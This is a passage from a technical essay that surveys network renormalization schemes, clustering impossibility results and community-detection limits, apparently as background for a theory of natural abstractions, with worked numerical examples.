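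The line of clerks is a simple example. We can group consecutive sheets into pairs and keep only the second sheet of each pair. The copying strength for the first coin then falls from λ = 0.8 to 0.8² = 0.64, because each step now covers two copies. Repeating this twice more gives 0.41 and then 0.17, and λ approaches zero as we continue. For the second coin, λ stays at 1. Repeating the procedure therefore separates information that dies out from information that persists, as the Telephone Theorem does.

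Grouping nodes into blocks, the first step of renormalization, is easy on a square grid. Cutting a 1,000 by 1,000 grid into 2 by 2 squares gives a 500 by 500 grid in which each block still has four neighbors, so one rule updates every coupling. In a network, a node's degree (its number of edges) can range from one to many thousands. If a block is everything within one hop of a node, the block around a hub (a node of very high degree) may contain a large part of the network, while the block around a node with a single edge contains only two nodes. Small-world networks are also hard to divide into blocks because a few hops reach almost every node.

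Most schemes for renormalizing networks join two blocks by an edge if any node in one has an edge to any node in the other. They differ in how they decide which nodes are near enough to share a block.

### Box covering by shortest paths

Song, Havlin and Makse (2005), in *Self-similarity of complex networks*, kept hops as the measure of distance. Their procedure covers the network with as few boxes as possible, where any two nodes in a box are fewer than ℓ hops apart. It then replaces each box with a single node, links two new nodes if any link ran between their boxes, and repeats until one node is left.

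On a square grid, the number of boxes falls with their width ℓ like ℓ⁻ᵈ with d = 2, so doubling the width divides the number by four. Song and colleagues found the same kind of power law in several real networks, with larger values of d. The share of nodes with degree k in these networks also falls roughly like k^(−γ).

| Network | Nodes | d | Boxes remaining when ℓ doubles | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
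| Part of the World Wide Web | 325,729 | 4.1 | 1 in 17 | 2.6 |
| Film actors who appeared together | 392,340 | 6.3 | 1 in 79 | 2.2 |
| Proteins of *E. coli* | 429 | 2.3 | 1 in 5 | 2.2 |
| Human proteins | 946 | 2.3 | 1 in 5 | 2.1 |
| Biochemical networks of 43 species (average) | varies | 3.5 | 1 in 11 | 2.2 |

Song and colleagues use hubs to explain how a covering can follow a power law even though the number of nodes within r hops of a random node grows exponentially with r (the small-world property). Almost every node is close to a hub, so neighborhoods grown from random nodes include the same hubs repeatedly, whereas a covering counts each hub only once.

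The degree distribution of the Web kept the same γ after several rounds of box covering. Other networks did not scale like the Web. For an Internet map of computers and routers, the number of boxes fell with box size faster than a power law. For the protein networks of the fruit fly and the bacterium *H. pylori* it fell exponentially, as one would expect if hops provide no range of scales. Song and colleagues suspected that these maps were incomplete. They also found no power law in the Barabási–Albert model with m = 3 and m = 5. This standard model grows a network by attaching each new node to m existing ones, with higher probability for those that already have many edges.

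*Complex networks renormalization* (2008) treats repeated box covering as a flow through the space of graphs, similar to the flows of spin systems, and reports that its main results hold for two different covering algorithms. But the self-similarity is limited. According to Gabrielli and colleagues, the degree distribution keeps its shape under box covering while correlations, clustering in particular, do not scale. (Clustering is the share of pairs of a node's neighbors that have an edge to each other.)

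The blocks are also ambiguous. Song and colleagues show a graph of eight nodes that one tiling covers with four boxes and another with five. Finding the smallest covering is computationally hard, so in practice people use whatever tiling their algorithm finds. For the Web, they found the same exponent with any covering, which is enough if the exponent is the goal. But a theory of abstraction must specify which nodes belong together, and that depends on the tiling.

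### Hidden coordinates on a circle

Geometric renormalization gives the network a space. García-Pérez, Boguñá and Serrano (2017), in *Multiscale unfolding of real networks by geometric renormalization*, assume that every node has a position on a hidden circle, which stands for similarity, and a hidden degree κ, which stands for popularity. Two nodes at distance d along the circle have an edge with probability

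p = 1 / (1 + χ^β), where χ = d / (μκκ′).

The constant μ sets the average degree, and β sets how sharply the probability falls with distance. At χ = 1 the probability is ½. Doubling a node's κ doubles the distance at which it connects with a given probability, so hubs have long edges and other nodes mostly have short ones.

The same model has a version in the hyperbolic plane, a curved surface where area grows exponentially with radius. Each node keeps its angle and gets a radius that falls by 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, whenever κ doubles, which puts hubs near the center. The probability of an edge then depends only on the hyperbolic distance between the two nodes. The exponential growth in area suits a small-world network, where the number of nodes within reach multiplies with each hop.

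The algorithm first searches for the coordinates that make the observed network most probable. It then goes around the circle and merges each pair of consecutive nodes, whether or not they have an edge. The hidden degree κ* of a block of two nodes follows from

κ*^β = κ₁^β + κ₂^β.

This rule follows from the odds p/(1 − p), which equal χ^(−β). If edges are improbable, the odds of an edge between two blocks are about the sum of the odds for all pairs of nodes across them. The nodes in a block are close together, so d is nearly the same for every pair, and the sum splits into a product with one factor for each block, the sum of κ^β over its nodes. The model therefore keeps its form at each step, with the same β and with μ and the circle's radius halved.

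García-Pérez and colleagues applied the method to six networks: the Internet at the level of its independently run subnetworks (23,748 nodes), airports (3,397), human metabolism (1,436), human proteins (4,100), chords in music (2,476) and adjacent words in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (7,377). When they divided each degree by the network's average degree, the degree distributions, the clustering and the correlations between neighbors' degrees kept the same shape at every scale. Tightly knit groups of nodes also survived, well enough that groups found in a much smaller copy gave a good partition of the original.

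The average degree changed. In large networks it should grow by a factor of 2^ν each time the number of nodes halves, where ν depends on β and γ. For the Internet, β = 1.44 and γ = 2.17, so ν = 2/(γ − 1) − 1 = 0.71 and the factor is 1.6. Four halvings would leave about 1,500 blocks and raise the average degree from 4.9 to about 35. All six networks have values of β and γ for which this growth continues until every block has an edge to every other.

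At coarse scales each block is a direct neighbor of most others, so few blocks lie between any two to act as a Markov blanket. This is a problem for using the blocks as distant chunks. García-Pérez and colleagues restore the original average degree by deleting edges at random, with probabilities taken from the model. *Train Small, Deploy Large* (2026), which uses geometric renormalization to transfer graph neural networks (neural networks that take graphs as input) from small networks to large ones, prunes edges in the same way. The replica resembles the original statistically, but the deleted edges represent real connections between blocks.

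García-Pérez and colleagues simulated the Ising model, the spread of an infection and the synchronization of oscillators on the original networks and on their pruned replicas. The overall magnetization, the share of infected nodes and the degree of synchrony followed very similar curves at all scales. This is good evidence that a small network can stand in for a large one, but it doesn't show that a block's state summarizes the states of the nodes inside it, because each simulation started afresh on the smaller network.

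### Resistance and random walks

Two older measures use every path between two nodes instead of only the shortest. Resistance distance is the electrical resistance between the two nodes if each edge is a 1-ohm resistor. Commute time is the average number of steps a random walker takes to go from one node to the other and back, picking an edge at random at each node.

Suppose node u has a single edge to v, which has no other edges, and ten separate two-edge paths to w. Node v is one hop from u, and w is two hops away. If each edge is a resistor with resistance 1, the resistance between u and v is 1. Each path to w has a resistance of 2, so the ten in parallel have a resistance of 2/10 = 0.2. By resistance, w is five times nearer to u than v is. Deleting one of the ten paths raises the resistance to w only to 2/9, or about 0.22.

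The commute times give the same ratio. A walker at w steps to one of the ten middle nodes, then moves to u or back to w with equal probability, so it takes 4 steps on average to reach u. Returning from u to w takes 4.4 steps on average rather than 4, because the walker sometimes goes to v first. The average round trip is therefore 8.4 steps. Going from v to u always takes one step, but going from u to v takes 41 on average, since only one of u's eleven edges leads to v, for an average round trip of 42 steps. In any connected graph, the commute time between two nodes is the resistance between them multiplied by twice the number of edges, which here is 2 × 21 = 42.

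Resistance does little to restore a range of distances on random graphs. In a large random graph where every node has ten edges, treating each node's surroundings as a tree gives a resistance of 0.2 between neighbors, 0.222 between nodes two hops apart, and 0.225 between very distant nodes. Nearly all of the resistance comes from the first few edges at either end, after which the current spreads over many paths. On an infinite square grid, by contrast, the resistance is 0.5 between neighbors and about 2 between nodes 100 steps apart, and it keeps growing with distance. Resistance thus corrects the misleading count of hops between u and v, but it cannot produce a wide range of distances in an expander.

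### The Laplacian scheme

Diffusion gives a way to choose the scale as well as the neighbors. Villegas, Gili and colleagues (2022), in *Laplacian Renormalization Group for heterogeneous networks*, start from the graph Laplacian L. This matrix has each node's degree on the diagonal, −1 for every pair of nodes with an edge, and 0 elsewhere. If some quantity, such as heat, flows along each edge at a rate equal to the difference between its two ends, then the matrix

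K = exp(−τL)

describes the result after a time τ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the share of a unit that started on node j and is on node i at time τ. It includes every path between them.

Villegas and colleagues merge nodes i and j when Kᵢⱼ is at least as large as the smaller of Kᵢᵢ and Kⱼⱼ. This means that one of the two nodes must hold at least as much of what started on the other as of what started on itself. Chains of such pairs form the blocks. At τ = 0 nothing has moved, so every node is its own block. As τ grows without limit, every entry of K approaches 1/N, where N is the number of nodes, and the network becomes a single block.

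The time τ therefore sets the resolution. On a regular grid, heat from any node spreads over a distance proportional to √τ, so choosing τ sets the block width. On an irregular network, the same τ gives blocks of different sizes and shapes in different places. To choose τ, Villegas and colleagues compute an entropy that falls from 1 to 0 as the heat spreads. They call its rate of fall per unit of log τ the specific heat, and look for peaks in it. They use the peak at short times because it gives the smallest useful blocks and allows more rounds of renormalization.

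A second version of the scheme works on patterns of heat instead of nodes. Each eigenvector of L is a pattern that keeps its shape and shrinks like exp(−λτ), where λ is its eigenvalue. The scheme discards the patterns with λ of at least 1/τ, which have mostly vanished by time τ, and rescales time. This leaves a matrix with weights between almost all pairs of nodes, which still has to be turned into a network. *From Spatial to Spectral* (2025) presents this reconstruction as the main practical difficulty and groups nodes by their strongest effective links. *Equilibrium-preserving Laplacian renormalization group* (2025) interprets the blocks as regions of local equilibrium, and its blocks reliably capture late diffusion. As with the gas in a box, once heat has spread evenly within a region, the total amount is enough to predict what the region passes on.

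Villegas and colleagues tested the first version on model networks of 4,096 nodes. Random trees and Barabási–Albert networks with m = 1 kept their average degree over many rounds. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any rule that builds blocks out of neighbors would give the same result. A Barabási–Albert network with m = 1 is itself a tree, merging neighboring nodes of a tree always produces a smaller tree, and every large tree has an average degree of almost exactly 2. The degree distribution also kept its shape, which the tree structure does not guarantee. Song and colleagues found no self-similarity in the Barabási–Albert model, and the disagreement may come partly from their using m = 3 and m = 5, which create loops.

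An Erdős–Rényi random graph with an average degree of 30 had only one scale under the scheme. At small τ every node stayed separate, and any τ that formed blocks lowered the average degree with each round until a single node remained. The absence of intermediate blocks is consistent with random graphs' lack of bottlenecks. Villegas and colleagues report that the degree distributions of two real networks, the metabolic networks of the plant *A. thaliana* and the fruit fly, hardly changed after one round.

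Caldarelli, Gabrielli and colleagues (2024), in *Laplacian Renormalization Group*, added tests on networks that grow by a known rule. As coarse-graining shrank these networks, their average degree, clustering and correlation between neighbors' degrees matched the values they had at the same size while growing. The paper also showed that the results depend on whether edges are weighted. In a network of US airports, weighting each edge by the number of flights in 2010 revealed differences at short scales that disappeared when edges were recorded only as present or absent.

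The graph of u, v and w shows that the Laplacian scheme and resistance distance can disagree, although both rest on diffusion. At τ = 0.5, node u holds 0.080 of the heat that started on u, 0.082 of the heat that started on v and 0.075 of the heat that started on w. The share from v is the largest because v has only one edge, so it still holds 63% of its own heat and passes it slowly to u. The Laplacian rule therefore merges u with v from about τ = 0.45 onward, while u and w do not meet its condition at any finite time.

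Resistance distance is the integral of Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ over all times τ. The heat that stays on v makes this integral large, so v counts as far away. The merging rule ignores that heat because it compares Kᵢⱼ only with the smaller of the two diagonal entries. "Near by diffusion" can mean either that two nodes exchange a lot of heat or that heat starting from either one ends up in much the same places.

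### A scheme that accepts any blocks

Diego Garlaschelli's group avoids the choice of blocks by looking for a model that keeps its form under every possible grouping. In the version that Gabrielli and colleagues describe, each node has a positive number x, its fitness, and two different nodes have an edge with probability

p = 1 − exp(−δxx′f).

The constant δ sets the overall density, and f is an optional factor for each pair of nodes that may depend on the distance between them. Setting f = 1 removes this dependence.

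When two nodes merge, their fitnesses add. Suppose δ = 0.1, and nodes with fitness 1 and 2 can each link to a third node with fitness 3. The probabilities of an edge to the third are 26% and 45%, so the chance of at least one edge is 1 − 0.74 × 0.55, or 59%. A single node of fitness 1 + 2 = 3 gives 1 − exp(−0.1 × 3 × 3), which is also 59%. The two agree because the probabilities of having no edge multiply, so their exponents add. Among models with independent edges, this formula is the only nontrivial one that keeps its form under every grouping of nodes.

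The group tested the model mainly on international trade. They used each country's gross domestic product as its fitness and made f decrease with geographic distance, so they only had to estimate δ from the network. They estimated δ at one level, then used it to predict the network for 183 countries and for groupings into 100 and 50 blocks. Gabrielli and colleagues report that the predictions agree very well with the observed degrees, neighbors' degrees and clustering at several levels. The group has also applied the model to trade between firms and between industries.

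In *Geometry-free renormalization of directed networks*, Lalli and Garlaschelli (2024) extended geometry-free renormalization to directed edges, which geometric distances and the standard Laplacian cannot represent because both are symmetric. Giving each node one number for outgoing edges and another for incoming edges did not reproduce real networks, so their model also had to include reciprocity, the tendency of edges to run both ways between the same two nodes.

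For a theory of abstraction, the scheme offers a compact summary of a block, its total fitness. With f = 1, the probability of an edge between two blocks depends only on their total fitnesses. But this result assumes that edges are independent once the fitnesses are known. The scheme also doesn't identify any nodes as near or far. When it does use distances, as in the trade network, it takes them from a map.

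### Whether the fitted geometry is real

Lalli and Garlaschelli object to every scheme that infers structure before it forms blocks, because the best-fitting structure may be an artefact of the method. A method that fits hyperbolic coordinates will return some for any network, even one with no geometry, and the same is true of methods that fit communities or diffusion scales. Villegas and colleagues similarly call the hidden space an "a priori" hypothesis, and they cite the need to prune edges as a sign of trouble.

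One reply is that the fitted model makes predictions. García-Pérez and colleagues grouped pairs of nodes by χ and found that the share of pairs joined by an edge followed the theoretical curve in all six networks, both in the originals and in the coarser copies. This agreement is partly built in, since the algorithm chose the coordinates to fit the edges, and the mathematics of the model preserves a good fit at the next scale. But the fit could still have been poor, because the model has only two numbers per node to account for all the edges.

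van der Kolk, Boguñá and Serrano (2024), in *Renormalization of networks with weak geometric coupling*, supply a stronger check by comparing blocks of consecutive nodes with blocks of random nodes. They generated networks of 65,536 nodes from the circle model with different values of β. At β = 0.5, random blocks preserved the clustering pattern, so position on the circle did not matter. From about β = 0.7, random blocks destroyed the pattern. At β = 0.8, blocks of consecutive nodes preserved it, and the probability of an edge still followed the theoretical curve, which it did not with random blocks.

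The comparison shows that one can detect when geometry matters, and it gives a test that a spurious geometry could fail. Its weakness as an answer to Lalli and Garlaschelli is that the synthetic networks were built with a hidden circle. For real networks, van der Kolk and colleagues report that degree distributions and clustering kept their shape when nodes were grouped into geometric blocks in a genetic network, a human protein network and the network of MathOverflow users. At the coarsest scales, the degrees became more uniform. Grouping the nodes of the same real networks into random blocks would be a more direct test.

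The values of β also suggest that geometry matters less in some networks than the first study implied. García-Pérez and colleagues fitted β = 1.001 for human proteins and 1.01 for Darwin's words, both barely inside the range their theory covered, β > 1. Van der Kolk and colleagues find that many real networks fit better with β between about 0.5 and 1. In that range, each halving of the nodes in a very large network roughly doubles the average degree, so the total number of edges stays constant and distant blocks become neighbors even faster.

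### Different blocks from the same network

Gabrielli and colleagues note that most coarse-graining methods would reduce to the same procedure on a regular lattice, but that the irregularity of real networks can make them inconsistent with each other. The methods disagree on the graph of u, v and w. Box covering with ℓ = 3 needs two boxes, because v and w are three hops apart. It treats two solutions as equally good, one that puts v alone in a box and all the other nodes in the second, and one that does the same with w. Grouping by resistance puts u with w before it puts u with v, while the Laplacian rule puts u with v.

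Guadagnuolo, Nurisso and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonic morphisms and dynamical invariants in network renormalization*, propose a way to compare such choices. They record a random walker only when it moves from one block to another. A coarse-graining preserves the walk exactly if, from any starting node in a block, the walker is equally likely to enter each of the neighboring blocks next. Mathematicians call such a map between graphs a harmonic morphism. In one of their examples, a walker starting from a certain node enters one neighboring block with probability 5/8 and the other with probability 3/8, so that coarse-graining does not preserve the walk exactly.

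This condition is close to what a natural abstraction requires. If it holds, an observer who knows the walker's block can't predict the next block any better by also knowing the exact node, though the node may still affect how long the walker takes to leave. Merging u with v satisfies the condition, because a walker can leave that block only from u, which has one edge to each of the ten middle nodes. Merging u with w violates it, because a walker starting from u goes to v one time in eleven, while one starting from w always goes to a middle node. In this graph, the test therefore agrees with the Laplacian rule rather than with resistance.

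Urakawa, who introduced harmonic morphisms between graphs, had already shown how to check for them node by node. A node passes if it has the same number of edges to each block that neighbors its own. Guadagnuolo and colleagues measured the share of passing nodes, averaged over blocks, for three schemes on 16 real networks, including a network of European roads. Under geometric renormalization, the share followed an S-shaped curve as the networks shrank. Under the Laplacian scheme, it was high at first, fell at intermediate sizes and rose again. In several networks the Laplacian scheme satisfied the condition exactly at particular scales, although its rule does not require this. The specific heat, which Villegas and colleagues use to choose τ, did not indicate these scales.

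The third scheme trains a graph neural network to choose blocks that keep the sum of the diagonal entries of exp(−τL), divided by the number of nodes, nearly the same after coarse-graining at all times τ. It gives only the probability that a node belongs to each block, so Guadagnuolo and colleagues drew 25 partitions for each network. The share of passing nodes was low at nearly every scale. A coarse-graining trained to match a network's overall diffusion can still change where a walker goes next, because the sum does not depend on which nodes exchange heat with each other.

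## Clusters and communities: one dataset, many defensible groupings

The schemes for renormalizing networks all start from a graph. Clustering is more general because it can start from any table of distances between items. It puts near items in the same group. In the theory of natural abstractions, the groups could serve as chunks, or an item's group could serve as a latent variable that summarizes what the members have in common. Either use requires that different people arrive at roughly the same groups.

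The choice of distance can change which points are grouped together. Suppose four oaks are 10 or 11 meters tall and 100 or 150 years old, with one tree for each combination. If a botanist measures height in meters and age in quarter-centuries, the trees lie at the corners of a rectangle with sides 1 and 2, and each tree's nearest neighbor is the one of the same age. If the botanist measures age in centuries, the age side shrinks from 2 to 0.5, and each tree's nearest neighbor is the one of the same height. A common remedy is to divide each measurement by its spread, but here that turns the rectangle into a square, where neither pairing is better.

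More measurements can help. If trunk width, bark depth and crown size were all correlated with age, almost any combination of them would separate old trees from young ones. A group that appears under most choices of measurement is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than one that depends on the unit of measurement. But people who agree on the distances may still disagree on the groups.

### Kleinberg's theorem

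The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg studied clustering with fixed distances in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002). A clustering function f takes a table d of distances between n points and returns a partition, a division of the points into groups that do not overlap. The distances must be symmetric, and positive between different points, but need not obey the triangle inequality. Kleinberg proposed three axioms:

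- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition.
- Richness: for every partition of the points, some table of distances makes f return it.
- Consistency: if f returns a partition for d, it returns the same one after any change that shrinks or keeps the distances within groups and stretches or keeps those between groups.

Kleinberg proved that for two or more points no clustering function satisfies all three.

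A short proof uses only two partitions. By richness, some table makes f put every point in its own group. Let M be the largest distance in that table. No two points share a group, so by consistency f returns the same partition for any table in which every distance is at least M. Richness also provides a table for which f puts all the points in one group. Multiplying that table by a large enough number brings every distance above M. By scale invariance f must still return one group, but by consistency it must put every point in its own group, which is a contradiction.

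The axioms still conflict if these two extreme partitions are excluded. *Kleinberg’s Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* explains that the theorem follows from a stronger one, which says that if f is scale invariant and consistent, its possible outputs never include both a partition and a subdivision of it. With four points, for example, they could not include both {A, B}, {C, D} and {A, B}, {C}, {D}.

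A clustering method can satisfy any two of the axioms. Single linkage starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. Different stopping rules give different results, as in this example of four points on a line.

| Stop when | Points at 0, 1, 3, 8 | Points at 0, 10, 30, 80 | Axiom that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| two groups are left | {0, 1, 3}, {8} | {0, 10, 30}, {80} | richness |
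| the next gap is above 1.5 | {0, 1}, {3}, {8} | four single points | scale invariance |
| the next gap is above 0.3 of the largest distance | {0, 1, 3}, {8} | {0, 10, 30}, {80} | consistency |

The first rule can never return three groups. The second can return different groups when the units change from centimeters to millimeters. The third, which stops at half the largest distance, violates consistency. If three points are all 1 apart, the limit is 0.5 and the points stay separate. Consistency requires the grouping to stay the same if one of those distances increases to 2, because the two points are in different groups. But the increase raises the limit to 1, and all three points merge.

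### Ways around the theorem

Consistency is the most disputed of the three axioms. It requires a grouping to stay the same after changes that strengthen the evidence for it, but such changes can also create smaller groups inside a group. For example, points at 0, 1, 3 and 8 might move to 0, 0.1, 2.1 and 8. No distance within {0, 1, 3} has grown, and no distance to the fourth point has shrunk, so a consistent function that returned {0, 1, 3}, {8} must group the points the same way again. But the first two points are now at least 20 times closer to each other than to the third, so it would be reasonable to put the third in a separate group.

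In 2008, Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman responded by applying the axioms to measures of clustering quality, which give every partition a score, instead of to clustering functions. One simple measure divides the smallest distance between groups by the largest step needed to connect the points inside a group. For the original four points, it gives 5/2 = 2.5 to {0, 1, 3}, {8} and 2/1 = 2 to {0, 1}, {3}, {8}. After the move, the first score rises to 2.95 and the second to 20. Consistency for a measure requires only that the first score not fall, so this measure satisfies it even though the second partition now scores higher. Ben-David and Ackerman showed that a quality measure can satisfy all three axioms at once.

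Another reply is to fix the number of groups, k, in advance. Richness then requires only that every partition into k groups be possible, and single linkage with the first stopping rule satisfies all three axioms. The contradiction disappears because no partition into k groups can be a subdivision of another partition into k groups. Fixing k works for a task such as sorting customers into five mailing lists, but it does not help a theory that has to explain how many kinds of thing there are.

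A third reply is to output a hierarchy, in which groups contain smaller groups. Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli showed in 2010 that single linkage is the only hierarchical method that satisfies a set of axioms different from Kleinberg's. Their hierarchies also record the distance at which groups merge. For the points at 0, 1, 3 and 8, the merges happen at 1, 2 and 5. Single linkage thus defines a new distance between two points, equal to the largest step that can't be avoided when moving from one to the other through the data points. A few stray points between two dense groups can make the groups very close by this measure.

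Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, stayed closer to Kleinberg's axioms. They dropped the merging distances and kept only the nested groups. Consistency now requires a partition in the hierarchy to stay there after any change that strengthens that partition. The hierarchy can gain {0, 1} inside {0, 1, 3} without losing the larger group. They also required that relabeling the points make no difference. This excludes methods that always merge two groups at a time, because three equally distant points give no reason to merge any two of them first.

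Kuroda and colleagues proved that uncountably many methods satisfy these axioms. One is a version of single linkage that merges all tied groups at once. Similar versions of complete, average and Ward linkage, which are other common merging rules, do not. The methods that satisfy the axioms can disagree a great deal, and none of them produces a hierarchy that always includes the groups found by all the others. But they all find any group that is sufficiently well separated from everything else, and any finite collection of them shares a nontrivial set of groups.

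This result is close to what the theory of natural abstractions predicts, since different learners agree on the clearest groups and differ on the rest. However, the learners all work from the same table of distances. Scale invariance covers a change of unit for the whole table, but the botanist changed the unit of only one side of the rectangle. Single linkage merges the oaks by age first with one table and by height first with the other. None of the axioms rules out either table.

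A similar impossibility theorem holds for networks, where only some pairs of points may have a distance. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) proves this for every connected graph with at least three nodes, even if richness covers only partitions into connected groups. It also proposes a different consistency axiom to avoid the impossibility.

### Modularity and the resolution limit

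In a network, clusters are usually called communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the network. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, describe finding communities as an ill-defined problem because researchers have not agreed on how to define a community or validate a method.

The most popular approach has been to maximize modularity, a score that Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. For a network with L edges,

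Q = Σ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²],

where the sum runs over the groups, lₛ is the number of edges inside group s and dₛ is the sum of its nodes' degrees. The first term is the share of edges that fall inside the group. The second is the share one would expect if the edges were placed at random while every node kept its degree.

Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, tested the score on a ring of 30 cliques (sets of nodes in which every pair has an edge). Each clique has five nodes and 10 edges, and one edge joins it to the next, so L = 30 × 11 = 330. The degrees in each clique add up to 22. If every clique is a group,

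Q = 30 × [10/330 − (22/660)²] = 0.876.

If neighboring cliques are merged in pairs, there are 15 groups, each with 21 internal edges and a total degree of 44:

Q = 15 × [21/330 − (44/660)²] = 0.888.

The merged pairs score higher, although cliques are the clearest communities possible. Merging two groups raises Q whenever the number of edges between them exceeds the number expected at random, which is the product of their total degrees divided by 2L. Here the expected number is 22 × 22/660 = 0.73, which is less than the one actual edge. In a ring of 20 cliques the expected number would be 1.1, so the cliques would stay separate. Whether two cliques count as two communities therefore depends on how many cliques are elsewhere on the ring. With more than 22 cliques, pairs score higher than single cliques, and with more than 66, triples score higher than pairs.

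Fortunato and Barthélemy found that modularity can miss any group with very few outside edges if it has fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges, where L is the number of edges in the network. In a network with a million edges, that threshold is 707. Two groups of 38 people, with everyone in each group knowing everyone else in it, would therefore be merged if a single friendship linked them. Groups with more outside edges can be missed even when they are much larger, with up to L/4 internal edges.

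Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, traced the resolution limit to modularity's random comparison, in which an edge can reach any node in the network. In a large network, even one edge between two particular groups is therefore more than expected by chance. When they took the same cliques and spread each one's outside connections evenly over all the others as weak edges, the total weights did not change, but the resolution limit disappeared. Modularity thus assumes a network without local structure, which is a poor assumption for finding out what is near what.

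The usual fix is to multiply the expected number of edges by a resolution parameter. *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (2026) tests this on a ring of 50 five-node cliques. Without a size limit, the standard algorithm recovered the cliques only when the parameter was between 5 and 40. When communities were limited to between two and eight nodes, it also succeeded at the default value of 1. Either way, someone has to choose the scale. *Hierarchical Community Detection in Bipartite Networks* (2026) corrects the condition for networks with two kinds of nodes, such as people and events. In a ring of 12 groups, each with two people who both attended the same two events, merging neighboring groups raises the score from 0.716 to 0.733.

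The constant Potts model instead compares groups with a fixed density of edges, merging two groups only if the share of possible edges between them exceeds a chosen value γ. Two neighboring five-node cliques have one edge out of 25 possible, so any γ between 0.04 and 1 keeps the cliques separate and whole, however long the ring is. Its proposers proved that the method has no resolution limit under a formal definition, which requires any subset of the groups in a network's best partition to be the best partition of the part they cover. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that this definition is too weak, because it is also met by a method that puts each connected piece of a network into one group, which would return the whole ring as a single community.

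### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Even when the partition with the highest modularity is sensible, many others score almost as well. Good and colleagues considered a network of k groups of similar size with few edges between them. Merging two of the groups lowers modularity by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the network is connected, there are at least 2^(k−1) ways to combine the groups. For 20 groups, that is at least 524,288 ways, and about 5 × 10¹³ if every group has edges to every other. Finding the best partition among the alternatives gets harder as the network becomes more modular.

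High-scoring partitions of the same network can disagree mostly about its largest communities, rather than about small details. Good and colleagues sampled such partitions of the metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, which has 482 nodes, and measured how different they were from each other. When they kept the nine largest groups of each partition and merged all the others into one, the average difference between partitions fell by only 0.05%, compared with 13% for a random network with the same degrees.

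The high-scoring partitions of the ring of cliques agree more, because they are all different combinations of whole cliques. Two learners who each maximized modularity might report different communities and still agree that nobody should split a clique. This agreement on small groups resembles the shared groups that Kuroda and colleagues found in hierarchies. The metabolic network shows that high-scoring partitions may not agree on large groups.

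Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that the ambiguity is not specific to any one score. Their first theorem is that a network alone does not determine which groups produced it, because different processes with different groups can create the same network. For example, any given network could come from a process that draws edges at random with no groups, or from one in which every node is its own group and each edge has probability 0 or 1.

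Peel and colleagues' main example is the Karate Club, a network of social ties among 34 members of a club that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often judge a method by whether it recovers the factions. Peel and colleagues used the stochastic block model, in which the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. With two groups, they found two distinct sets of likely partitions. One was close to the factions, and the other, which was more likely, separated leaders from followers. A degree-corrected version of the model, which lets nodes in the same group have different numbers of edges, favored a partition close to the factions.

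The two partitions may be compatible. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, found the same two partitions and then looked for four groups. The best four-group result split each faction into members with many ties and members with few. Each member has both a faction and a status, and a two-group partition captures only one of them. In terms of natural latents, the network may contain two summary variables.

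Peel and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that every community detection method has the same average accuracy when all possible problems are weighted equally. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* points out that, in practice, every algorithm must choose how many communities a network has, and any way of choosing does better on some inputs and worse on others. In *No free lunch in community detection?*, Peixoto (2021) replies that equal weighting conflicts with Occam's razor. Nearly all the problems in such an average pair a network with groups unrelated to its edges, and no method could solve those. People look for communities in networks that they expect to have structure, and some methods can be better than others on such networks. Peel and colleagues note that this is compatible with the theorem, which does not apply to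 a restricted set of problems.

### Groups that leave no recoverable trace

The block model also makes it possible to ask when groups are recoverable at all. Suppose a network has N nodes in q equal groups. Two nodes have an edge with probability c_in/N if they are in the same group and c_out/N otherwise, and the average degree is c. Decelle and colleagues predicted that efficient methods can recover the groups in large networks when

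|c_in − c_out| > q√c.

With two groups this is an exact limit. Mathematicians later proved that no method does better than guessing at or below it, however much computation it uses.

In a network with an average degree of 3, if 75% of a typical node's edges go to its own group, then c_in = 4.5 and c_out = 1.5. The difference of 3 is below the threshold of 2√3 ≈ 3.46, so the groups are undetectable. At 80% the difference is 3.6 and a method can find them, although with many mistakes. The required share falls as networks get denser, to about 66% for an average degree of 10 and 55% for an average degree of 100.

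The condition is again the Kesten–Stigum threshold, because a node's surroundings in such a network look like a tree and each neighbor's group label is like a noisy copy of the node's own. The 75% and 80% cases correspond to λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 in the tree with three children per node.

Decelle and colleagues found that when a network has more than four groups, and members are more likely to link within their own group, there is a narrow range below the threshold where the groups are detectable in principle but where they believed no fast algorithm could find them. Recent evidence for this comes from low-degree polynomials, a class of calculations that captures many known fast algorithms. *Low degree conjecture implies sharp computational thresholds in stochastic block model* (2025) derives the hardness of recovery below the threshold from a general conjecture about this class. One difficulty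 for such a proof is that counting triangles can give a better-than-even guess about whether groups exist, even below the threshold, though this is much weaker than knowing who belongs to them.

The gap between detecting groups and recovering them widens with the number of groups. *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (Chin, Mossel and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which the number of groups, q, grows with the number of nodes, N. Efficient recovery remains possible above the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Below it, detecting that there are groups is easy, but low-degree polynomials fail to recover them as long as q is much smaller than √N. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) also finds that the gap appears as soon as q grows without limit.

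With more than about √N groups, the old threshold no longer holds. In sparse networks, the groups can be recovered even below it by counting certain long paths that never immediately turn back. Chin and colleagues proposed a new threshold. In *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than $\sqrt{n}$ Communities*, Carpentier and Giraud (2025) proved that low-degree polynomials fail below this new threshold at any density of edges, and that fast recovery is also possible above it in some denser networks.

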